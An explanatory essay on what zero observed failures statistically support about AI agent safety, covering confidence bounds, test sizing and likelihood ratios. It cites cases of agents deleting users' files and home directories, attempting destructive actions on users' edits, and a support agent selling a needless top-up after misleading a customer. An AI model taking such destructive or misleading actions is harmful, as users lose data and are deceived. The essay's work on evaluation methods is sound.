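# What observing zero failures licenses us to conclude about agent safety

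## What a count of zero failures is a count of

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task on its own, running commands, editing files and calling other software. Developers test agents for safety by running them many times and counting the unsafe events, and the count is often zero. Statisticians use the term "zero-numerator problem" for estimating the probability of an event that could happen but has not yet happened in the data. The natural estimate of the failure rate is zero divided by the number of tests, which is zero. Few people would put much trust in that estimate, and statistical work on the problem concerns what to use instead.

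Suppose a company wants an agent to tidy its shared files. It first tests the agent on 200 tasks, using copies of the real folders, and in all 200 runs the agent deletes nothing it should have kept. (A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to finish.) Agents do sometimes delete files they should keep. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI found "a handful" of cases and said such deletions happen extremely rarely.

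A reader may take any of three statements from the company's result:

1. The testers saw no wrongful deletion in 200 runs.
2. The agent's failure rate is below some number.
3. The agent cannot delete files wrongly.

Only the statement about what the testers saw is an observation, and even that depends on whether the person or program that checked the folders afterwards judged all 200 runs correctly. A limit on the failure rate is an inference that requires a model connecting the rate to the count. No finite number of runs can show that the agent cannot fail. An agent that wrongly deletes something once in 10,000 runs on average would have about a 98% chance of completing 200 runs without doing so. However many runs the company adds, an agent with a low enough failure rate would be just as likely to pass.

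People sometimes have good grounds for saying "cannot". If the operating system gives the agent read-only access to a folder, the agent cannot delete its contents, provided the access control works. This conclusion rests on the system's design, and 200 clean runs add little support. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, similarly distinguish evidence that safety-critical software has no faults from evidence that its failure rate is below a given limit. They also hold that nobody can be certain of either claim, because doubts remain about the assumptions and the evidence.

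### The model behind a failure rate

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) that software has a failure rate because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable sequence, and some of them trigger a fault that was there from the beginning. The program itself does not wear out, and for a given input it is either right or wrong.

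Agents add randomness of their own. A language model usually picks each next word or command by a weighted random draw, so the same agent can do a task well a thousand times and badly the next. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study this second source of randomness in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They hold the task fixed and treat failure as a yes-or-no function of the whole run, for example whether the agent issued a combination of commands that deleted important data.

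The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that a trial drawn from a stated distribution ends in failure. For an agent, p averages over the randomness in both which task comes up and what the agent does.

The model itself is the one for tossing a biased coin. One trial passes without failure with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, their probabilities multiply, and if p is the same for each, every factor is the same. The probability of k failures in n trials is then the binomial formula, C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials fail. For k = 0 it shrinks to

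P(no failures in n trials) = (1 − p)^n.

For the company's 200 runs, if each counts as an independent trial, the formula gives these values:

| True failure rate | Chance that 200 trials show no failure | Average failures in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004% | 50,000 |
| 1% | 13% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 100 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 99.98% | 1 |

Zero failures in 200 trials is strong evidence against a failure rate of 5%, since an agent that bad would almost never pass every trial, but it is hardly any evidence against a rate of 0.1%. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that zero failures in n trials does not exclude is roughly 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 trials.

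The middle column gives the chance of a clean test, assuming a particular failure rate. It is easy to misread this as the chance that the agent has that failure rate, given a clean test. Calculating that would also require a prior judgement about which rates were plausible before the test.

The formula also holds only under certain conditions. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists them for engineers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from an operating log and get a reliability level. The outcome of each trial must not depend on earlier trials, the probability of failure must stay constant, the software must start each time from the same defined state, and the testers must detect every failure and raise no false alarms. Ladkin and Littlewood add that somebody has to establish all this before the calculation, which they concede might not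 be easy.

Agents can break these conditions in ordinary ways. If an agent keeps notes from one task to the next, its fiftieth run starts from a different state than its first. If the developer adjusts the instructions halfway through the test, p changes during the test. Restoring the same folders, empty memory and configuration before every run prevents both problems.

### What the tester must settle first

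An evaluator has to specify five things before doing any arithmetic: what counts as a failure, what counts as a trial, the distribution the trials come from, the version of the agent (including its tools and settings), and the grader. These choices matter because, as Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a measured rate of harm depends on the test procedure, scoring rule, assumed threat and sampling method as well as the model. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

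A *failure* is the unsafe event that the testers count, as they defined it before the test. People tend to remember the definition later as broader than it was. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its coding models, warns that a harmless-looking instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that permanently erase work. OpenAI's evaluation for this risk measures whether the agent preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. A perfect score would not show whether the agent mails files to the wrong person. The company with the shared folders likewise has to decide whether to count moving a file to the recycle bin, or attempting a deletion that the access controls block. As Kaur points out, a stricter rule counts more events and so produces a larger p. Testers who don't settle the rule until they have read the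 transcripts can exclude a borderline run without any dishonest intent.

A *trial* is the unit that counts as one independent chance to fail. It may be a run, a task or a whole attack campaign, and choosing the wrong one can greatly change the result. Suppose the 200 runs were 20 tasks, each repeated ten times. One agent fails at random in 1% of runs, whatever the task. Another always fails on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. Both have a failure rate of 1%, but the first has a 13% chance of getting through all 200 runs without failing, and the second has an 82% chance. The second agent's ten runs of a task all have the same outcome, so they count as only one trial.

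Security testing raises the same difficulty. In Kaur's account, an expert who sends an AI system a hundred probes, each shaped by the answer to the last, has run only one trial. Kaur also discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an earlier chatbot. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that the model did worse than a fixed refusal on four prompts, or about 1.2%. Users receive individual responses, though, and the rate per response cannot be calculated because the card does not give the number of bad ones among the 1,640.

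Hours of operation can mislead in the same way. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. In their view, the only plausible trial in this case is a full run of the system, from switching it on to switching it off, including all the input it received, and the logs contain far fewer runs than hours.

The trials are drawn from a *test distribution*, the mix of situations that the testers sample, and p is the failure rate for that mix. OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits mid-task. A test suite in which nobody else touches the files would therefore give a lower rate than one in which colleagues are working in the same folder, and each rate would be correct for its own mix. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*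 (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. We can't use the formula to check whether the company's 200 tasks resemble what its staff will ask for.

Whether an agent fails can also depend heavily on its settings. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on the coding agent Codex, the GPT-5.6 deletions most commonly occurred when the user had switched on full access and ran Codex without its sandbox, the barrier that confines it to a working folder (reproduced in Willison, 2026). To set up a temporary folder, the model tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory by mistake. The Decoder adds that, according to OpenAI, instructions to be especially persistent make the model's destructive behaviour worse. A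 user could therefore have learned very little from 200 clean runs inside the sandbox about how the same model would behave outside it.

A new model version can also change the failure rate. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for destructive behaviour in an internal simulation as 0.003% for GPT-5.5 and 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly a sixfold rise. If these are rates per run, the older model would show no failures in a 200-run test 99.4% of the time and the newer one 96% of the time, so a test of that size could not reliably distinguish them.

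Finally, a *grader*, which may be a person, program or model, has to decide whether each run contained a failure. A script that compares file names before and after a run will catch a deleted file but miss one that the agent emptied. Any failure the grader misses counts as a success, so a count of zero can come from a poor grader as well as from a safe agent. This is why Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mathematics applies to real failures, not observed ones.

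### Small rates and many runs

Even a very low failure rate can produce many failures if the agent runs often enough. The average number of failures is the failure rate, p, times the number of runs, n. At a rate of one in a million, an agent that does a million runs a day will fail once a day on average, or 365 times a year. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or about 63%. If they aren't independent, the average is the same, but the failures may cluster. A faulty update might cause thirty failures in one afternoon, followed by none for a month.

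For the company that needs 200 runs a year, the same agent would fail on average once in 5,000 years. Whether a failure rate of one in a million is good enough depends on how much the agent is used and how much harm a failure does. The harm can range from the nuisance of a deleted draft that the backup restores to the loss of a production database, which may end a business. Yang and colleagues consider a future in which more than a billion users run agents continuously, where even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures.

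### Earlier encounters in medicine and engineering

Doctors met this problem first. In 1983 Hanley and Lippman-Hand asked, in the title of a paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a 2002 article in *The American Statistician*, takes up one of their examples. Doctors had given a new contrast medium, a substance that makes organs show up on X-ray images, to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The old medium caused such reactions in about 15 patients per 10,000. If the new medium were exactly as risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the clean record is weak evidence that the new medium is safer.

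Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), surgeons in Cologne, repeated this lesson in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for fellow surgeons who were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of keyhole operations.

Engineers started from a required failure rate. For critical systems in civil aircraft, the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement is less extravagant than it sounds. But it is hard to demonstrate by testing. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers running ten copies side by side would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure.

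Reactor engineers instead state an emergency shutdown system's failure rate per demand, because the system sits idle until something calls on it. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, cites a requirement of less than one failure in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence". The requirement was one in ten million for Britain's Sizewell B and one in a billion for the proposed UK EPR reactor. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted, fast and cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible. The doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the oracle, their word for the grader.

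## Calculating the highest failure rate consistent with zero failures

To calculate the highest failure rate consistent with zero failures, testers first choose a probability threshold. They then rule out any failure rate at which the probability of seeing zero failures would be below that threshold. The threshold is usually 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence.

The chance of a clean test, (1 − p)^n, falls steadily as p rises, so exactly one value of p makes it equal to 5%:

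1. (1 − p)^n = 0.05
2. 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)
3. p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The result is the *upper bound*. An agent with any higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. For the company's 200 runs, 0.05^(1/200) is about 0.9851, so the upper bound is 1.49%.

A shortcut makes this easy to do mentally. Taking the logarithm of the first line gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in their 1983 paper. Since np is the average number of failures in n trials, a test with no failures excludes rates that would produce three or more failures on average.

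| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

The approximation 3/n is poor for very small tests. With ten trials it is four percentage points too high, and with three trials it gives 100% when the exact bound is 63%. From 30 trials on, the two differ by less than half a percentage point. The approximation is higher than the exact bound for every n, so it always errs on the side of caution.

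For large tests, the choice of formula hardly matters, but using zero instead of the bound can matter a great deal. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a diagnostic test with no false positives in 13,000. The exact bound on the false-positive rate is 2.9954/13,000, almost the same as 3/13,000. If the true rate were zero, every positive result would be genuine, but at the upper bound only 1.7% would be, because the condition was so rare.

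The bound depends on the size of the test, so a high bound is not a sign of a dangerous agent. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder in which no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12%, and the smallest series had the highest bounds. An agent with no failures in 50 trials has an upper bound of about 6%, but it may well be safer than one with no failures in 1,000.

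*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) applies the exact formula to recorded runs of a customer-service agent for a telephone company. The agent attempted 114 tasks four times each, for a total of 456 runs, and never broke a rule against making more than one tool call in a message. The upper bound on the rate of breaking this rule is 2.6% if each task counts as one trial and 0.66% if each run does. Huang calls the lower figure optimistic because runs of the same task are related.

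Huang also points out that such a bound covers only the rule as written. Another rule required the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling more data, and the agent obeyed it in all 181 runs where it applied. The resulting bound applies to how often the agent skips the check, but not to how often it ignores the result. In one of those runs, the agent found that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer that plenty was left, and sold a top-up anyway.

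### Other confidence levels, counts and units

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the 5% threshold and the count of zero. If either changes, so does the number:

| Result and type of bound | Approximate bound | Exact bound for 200 trials |
|---|---|---|
| No failures, 95% upper bound | 3.0/n | 1.49% |
| No failures, upper end of a two-sided 95% interval | 3.7/n | 1.83% |
| No failures, 99% upper bound | 4.6/n | 2.28% |
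| One failure, 95% upper bound | 4.7/n | 2.35% |

All of these come from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For k observed failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. With one failure, the equation becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05, where the first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. This equation has no neat solution, but software can compute the bound as the 95th percentile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

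*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to test control software that a vendor supplies without revealing how it works. The paper counts an episode as a failure if the software breaks a safety limit or doesn't achieve its goal, because otherwise a program could reach zero safety violations by ending every episode immediately. Similarly, an agent could avoid ever deleting the wrong file by giving up on every task.

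Dismissing a failure as a fluke makes the upper bound too low. If the company's agent had wrongly deleted one file in 200 runs and the testers had not counted it, they would have reported an upper bound of 1.49% when the data supported a bound of 2.35%.

The 3.7/n version comes from a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025. Many statistical programs return this interval by default. Two people with the same 200 failure-free runs may therefore correctly report upper bounds of 1.5% and 1.8%, and a reader can't compare them without knowing whether each is one-sided or two-sided.

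After zero failures, the lower end of the confidence interval is always zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) got this result when it applied the Clopper-Pearson method to a language model's sampled outputs, none of which were harmful. A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but it cannot distinguish a rate just below that bound from a rate of one in a billion.

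For systems that run continuously, it is more natural to count hours or miles than trials. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT). This equals 5% when r is 3.0/T. An agent that has monitored a server for 600 hours without a failure therefore has an upper bound of 0.005 failures per hour, or one in 200 hours. With one failure in T hours, the bound is 4.7/T.

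The constant rate is a strong assumption for agents. It implies that 600 one-hour sessions are as informative as one 600-hour session. If an agent fails mainly late in long sessions, for example because it loses track of earlier instructions, the short sessions will miss most of its failures.

### Why the textbook interval fails at zero

Introductory statistics courses teach a different interval for a proportion, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value. For a proportion, it is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of failures and n is the number of runs. When p̂ is zero, the standard error is also zero for any n, so the interval runs from zero to zero. Even three runs without a failure would then appear to prove that the agent never fails.

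This happens because the formula uses the data to estimate how much the results vary, and identical results show no variation. The bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data, fails for the same reason, since every sample from 200 clean runs is also clean. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), written for emergency doctors, noted that the usual approximate methods cannot handle zero adverse events and that studies commonly left out the interval in such cases.

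Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true value. If an agent's failure rate is 0.1%, 82% of 200-trial tests will show no failures. In those tests, the textbook 95% interval runs from zero to zero and misses the true rate, so its coverage is 18% instead of 95%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, point out that for any fixed number of trials, coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches zero. Adding trials does not reliably improve coverage either. At a true rate of 0.5%, they found coverage of 94.5% with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592.

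Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found the same fault in tests of language models. In their simulations, the textbook interval with 100 questions contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. The shortfall is mild partly because they spread the simulated accuracies evenly between 0 and 100%, so few lay near the ends, where the interval is worst. Safety tests usually deal with rates near zero, which is one of those ends.

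Both groups recommend an interval that Wilson proposed in 1927. It uses the same normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate failure rate instead of the observed one. After zero failures in n trials, its upper end is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. For 200 trials this gives 1.88%, close to the Clopper-Pearson figure of 1.83%.

The agreement is partly luck. At one-sided 95% confidence (z = 1.645), the Wilson bound for 200 trials is 1.33%, below the exact bound of 1.49%. An agent with a failure rate just above 1.33% would pass all 200 trials 6.8% of the time, more than the nominal 5%.

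Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative", because its coverage is often well above 95%, and Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson's interval. Their advice suits someone who wants a good estimate of a model's accuracy, but a safety claim needs a guarantee. Brown and colleagues make an exception for users who need coverage never to fall below the stated level, and GS and colleagues chose Clopper-Pearson for this reason. After zero failures, the one-sided bound is also as low as it can be while keeping that guarantee. If a method reported less than 1.49% for 200 clean trials, some agents with failure rates above the reported bound would pass all 200 trials more than 5% of the time.

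### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how the method performs over many tests. If an agent's true failure rate is above the bound for a clean test, the agent will produce a clean result at most 5% of the time. This does not imply that an agent that has passed has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a failure rate of 1.6%, and that testers run 200 trials on each. About 40 agents will complete the test without a failure, and the testers will report a 95% upper bound of 1.49% for each of them, which is below the true rate. The other 960 will fail at least once and receive a bound of 2.35% or more, which is above it. The bounds are therefore correct for 96% of the agents, but wrong for every agent that passed. If all 1,000 agents had a failure rate of 0.1% instead, every bound would be correct. The number of misleading clean results thus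 depends on the failure rates of the agents tested, and assigning a probability to an agent's failure rate requires some prior evidence about those rates.

Zero failures in testing also do not predict zero failures in use. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same bound for false alarms from a detector of AI-written text, and cautions against reading it as a prediction of zero errors. An agent whose failure rate equaled the upper bound would fail three times, on average, in its next 200 runs.

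Confidence is also different from reliability. A tester might be 95% confident that an agent succeeds in at least 95% of its runs. The first figure reflects the risk that the test misleads them, and the second means they will tolerate failure in up to 5% of runs. As GS and colleagues explain, the tolerable failure rate is a decision about risk in deployment. More confidence in the test does not make a 5% failure rate more acceptable.

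The guarantee holds only if the testers choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose they revise the agent's instructions after each failure and start counting again, but the agent continues to fail in 2% of runs. It will need about 2,800 runs, on average, to produce 200 in a row without a failure. If the testers then report only that streak, they will claim an upper bound of 1.49% for an agent whose failure rate is 2%. *Two Conformal Constructions* notes that testers who use the results to decide when to stop need a sequential method.

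### Claims about several kinds of failure

Safety reports often cover many kinds of harm. Suppose a developer runs n separate trials in each of 20 categories and reports an upper bound of 3/n for every category with no failures. Each bound has 95% confidence on its own. But if the true failure rate were just above 3/n in all 20 categories, each would still have nearly a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the developer would have a 64% chance of reporting at least one false bound.

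The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the claims. With 20 categories, each gets 0.25%, and the equation becomes (1 − p)^n = 0.0025. Since −ln 0.0025 is about 6.0, the upper bound for each category is about 6/n. For 200 trials per category, the exact bound rises from 1.49% to 2.95%. The bound grows slowly as the number of claims increases, reaching about 7.6/n with 100 categories.

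This gives a limit for each category, but a user may care more about the chance that a run goes wrong in any way. Huang proves that bounds for the same deployment can be combined by adding them up and adding up their permitted chances of error. This holds even if the failures are not independent, as when the same runs tend to break several rules. But the total can be too high to be useful. Twenty bounds of 2.95%, for example, add up to 59%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly objects that combining several rule-of-three bounds gives a more pessimistic result than the 5% level implies.

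Testers can often avoid the sum by checking each of the same 200 runs for all 20 kinds of harm and counting a run as a failure if it contains any of them. If no run fails, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 1.49%. No single kind of harm can have a higher rate than the total, so 1.49% is also an upper bound for each of the 20, with no correction.

Separate tests need no correction either if the developer commits in advance to make the claim only when all 20 show zero failures. If one category had a true failure rate above the bound, it would show zero failures less than 5% of the time, so the chance of all 20 doing so would also be below 5%. Developers who publish a table of results usually make no such commitment and report the categories with zero failures alongside the others. A reader who picks a zero from that table should use 6/n as the upper bound.

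## Choosing the number of trials for a given safety claim

A company that knows what failure rate it can tolerate can turn the calculation round and ask how many clean trials would support its claim. It picks a limit, p, and the largest chance, α, that it will accept of an agent at that limit passing the test. It then needs (1 − p)^n to be no more than α, which gives

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − p)).

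For small p, the required number of trials is about 3/p when α is 5% and about 4.6/p when α is 1%. A *false certification* occurs when an agent passes even though its failure rate exceeds the claimed limit. This risk is at most α, because the higher an agent's failure rate, the less likely it is to pass.

| Claimed limit | Trials for 5% false certification | Trials for 1% false certification | Cost of the 5% test at $2 a run |
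|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | $598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | $5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | $59,912 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | $599,144 |

The assumed price of $2 per run is meant to cover the model, a fresh copy of the folders and an automated grader, and each run counts as one trial. If a person also spends five minutes on each transcript at $48 an hour, a run costs $6 and the test for a limit of 1 in 1,000 costs about $18,000. A limit ten times stricter makes the test ten times as expensive, but cutting the risk of false certification from 5% to 1% raises the cost by only about half.

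A limit of 1 in 1,000 may be strict enough for the company that makes 200 runs a year, though supporting it takes 2,995 trials, or about fifteen years of the company's normal use. Even 1 in 100,000 may be too high for a supplier whose customers make a million runs a day, and supporting that limit would cost about $600,000.

### Rejecting agents that are safe enough

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and reject an agent that meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 runs, and the test requires 2,995 trials without a failure, which sets α at 5%. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is ten times safer than required, but its chance of passing is 0.9999^2,995, or 74%, so testers would reject it 26% of the time. They would reject an agent twice as safe as required 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing a zero-failure test with α at 5%, an agent must be about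 58 times safer than the limit.

A single failure in such a test is thus poor evidence that the agent is too dangerous. One failure in 2,995 trials is an observed rate of about 1 in 3,000, well below the limit. But the upper bound on the true rate is about 1 in 630, which is above the limit, so the test doesn't establish whether the agent is safe enough.

Testers can reduce this problem by planning a longer test and allowing some failures. For each plan below, an agent at the limit of 1 in 1,000 has at most a 5% chance of passing:

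| Failures allowed | Trials | Cost at $2 a run | Chance of passing at 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | $5,990 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | $9,484 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | $12,588 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,752 | $15,504 | 46% | 99% |

Allowing one failure adds 58% to the number of trials and cuts the risk of rejecting the ten-times-safer agent from 26% to 8%. The risk falls much less for the agent that fails once in 2,000 trials, because distinguishing that rate from 1 in 1,000 takes far more data. GS and colleagues show the same pattern for a failure-rate limit of 5% at 90% confidence. Their plan requires 45 trials if it allows no failures, 77 for one and 132 for three. Allowing 100 failures requires 2,275 trials, and an agent can pass with an observed failure rate of 4.4%, close to the limit.

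Whether a test plan should allow any failures depends on how serious they would be. A company can reasonably allow one misplaced draft in 4,742 runs. But if the agent wipes a production database during the test, few companies will release it, even if the plan allowed one failure.

### The test miles for driverless cars

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock on how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The benchmark is the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that human drivers caused in the United States in 2013. The report assumes a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, or 21.9 million miles a year.

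"Driving to Safety" starts with a test in which nobody dies. Dividing 3.0 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles, or 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars. The paper calls this a lower bound because real cars will have some fatal crashes. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have only about a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

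Kalra and Paddock therefore worked out how far a fleet would have to drive if deaths did occur. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Showing that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers is safer would take 5 billion miles, with only a 50% chance of success. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or 518 years. For a fleet that is only 5% safer, the figure was 215 billion miles.

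The paper's arithmetic is correct for its formulas, but 11 billion miles is slightly low because the approximation sets the pass mark using the variation expected from the safer fleet. Using the variation expected at the human rate, which determines the risk of a false pass, gives about 13 billion miles. The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that developers cannot show by test driving alone that their cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

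The time required depends heavily on the size of the fleet. With 2,000 cars, driving the 275 million miles would take about seven and a half months. Developers can copy an AI agent far more easily than a car, so money and the supply of realistic tasks are likely to limit them before time does. More common events also take less time to test for. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the fleet of 100 cars would need only 3.9 million injury-free miles, which would take two months.

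Kalra and Paddock point out that both kinds of error can lead to deaths, since a false pass puts dangerous cars on the road and a false rejection delays cars that would have saved lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* adds that cars in widespread use would cover more miles and so improve faster. A comparable argument for an agent has to compare its errors with those people would make doing the same work. If the company's staff wrongly delete files more often than the agent does, more files will be lost without the agent.

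### How far a clean result shifts the odds

A limit on the failure rate does not tell a reader how much a clean test should change their mind. Kaur approaches this by naming two possible failure rates and asking how well the result separates them. The measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one. Multiplying the earlier odds on the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. For n clean trials the ratio is

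[(1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low)]^n.

Kaur sets the lower rate at half the higher, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most commonly claim. With 520 prompts and failure rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the chance of seeing no failures is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should, after seeing no failures, lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%. The test barely distinguishes the two rates because both usually produce no failures in 520 trials.

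One failure in 520 trials has a ratio of 1.54, which would move the same person from 50% to 61%. This is a bigger shift than the clean result gives, but the comparison changes with the rates:

| Rates compared, with 520 trials | Ratio for no failures | Ratio for one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

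A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and ratios below 1 favour the lower rate. As the rates get smaller, the ratio for a clean result approaches 1 and the ratio for one failure approaches 2. One failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when the higher rate is below about 0.69/n, or 0.13% for 520 trials, and weaker evidence when it is above that.

Kaur found that a clean result can outweigh a single failure, but when the higher of the two failure rates being compared is above about 0.27%, both results favor the lower rate. At a rate of 1%, testers would expect about five failures in 520 trials, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate, though weaker evidence than seeing none.

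Separately, a failure is evidence that the agent can do the harmful thing at all. If testers reproduce the failure and have only a 1% chance of being mistaken about it, the likelihood ratio in favour of "it can" is 100. No number of clean trials provides comparably strong evidence that it can't.

Kaur's table of claims gives the number of clean trials each one needs:

| Claim | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
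|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Any number of trials without a failure supports some upper bound on the failure rate, though the bound may be high. Limiting false certification to 5% takes fewer trials than shifting the odds by a factor of 10, even though 5% suggests odds of 20 to 1. This is because the 20 to 1 figure comes from comparing an agent at the limit with one that never fails. Against an agent that fails half as often as the limit, the 299 trials needed for the 5% standard shift the odds by a factor of only 4.5.

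The number of trials needed therefore depends heavily on which two rates are compared. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, reaching a likelihood ratio of 10 takes 4,602 trials when the lower rate is half the higher one, but 2,558 when it is a tenth. Readers can't judge a likelihood ratio unless the report gives both rates.

The number of trials needed depends on how harmful each error would be. Suppose that releasing an agent with the higher failure rate would be L times as harmful as needlessly delaying one with the lower rate. Releasing the agent then does less harm on average once the odds that it has the higher rate fall below 1/L. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, and both are equally likely at the start, a company that sets L at 100 needs 9,204 trials without a failure to bring the odds down to 0.01. At $2 a trial, that costs about $18,400. With L at 2, the company needs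 1,386 trials. Good earlier evidence that the agent has the lower rate reduces the number by lowering the starting odds.

For very rare failures, the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical. Kaur calculates that if a developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials, observing zero failures cannot halve the odds on the higher rate once that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur advises developers in that position to stop enlarging their benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

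Testers can also reduce the number of trials they need by making each one more probing. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an expert's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If a single campaign fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Reaching that ratio with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at the 0.001 rate. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, the ratio is only 0.67. Testers therefore have to measure the attack's success rate on a model known to be unsafe and also estimate it for safe ones.

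### Stopping a test early

Testers can stop a zero-failure test at the first failure, because later runs can't change the result. This makes bad agents cheap to reject. An agent that fails in 1% of runs takes 100 runs on average to fail for the first time, which costs about $200 instead of $5,990 for the full test.

Stopping because the results look good is riskier. Suppose the testers plan 2,995 trials with no failures allowed, and see one failure. They continue to 4,742 trials, since a plan allowing one failure would also have been valid. If they see a second failure, they continue to 6,294. Each plan on its own has a 5% risk of false certification, but an agent at the limit has three chances to pass. Its overall chance of passing is 7.6% after the second stage and 9.4% after the third, and it keeps rising as long as the testers are willing to continue.

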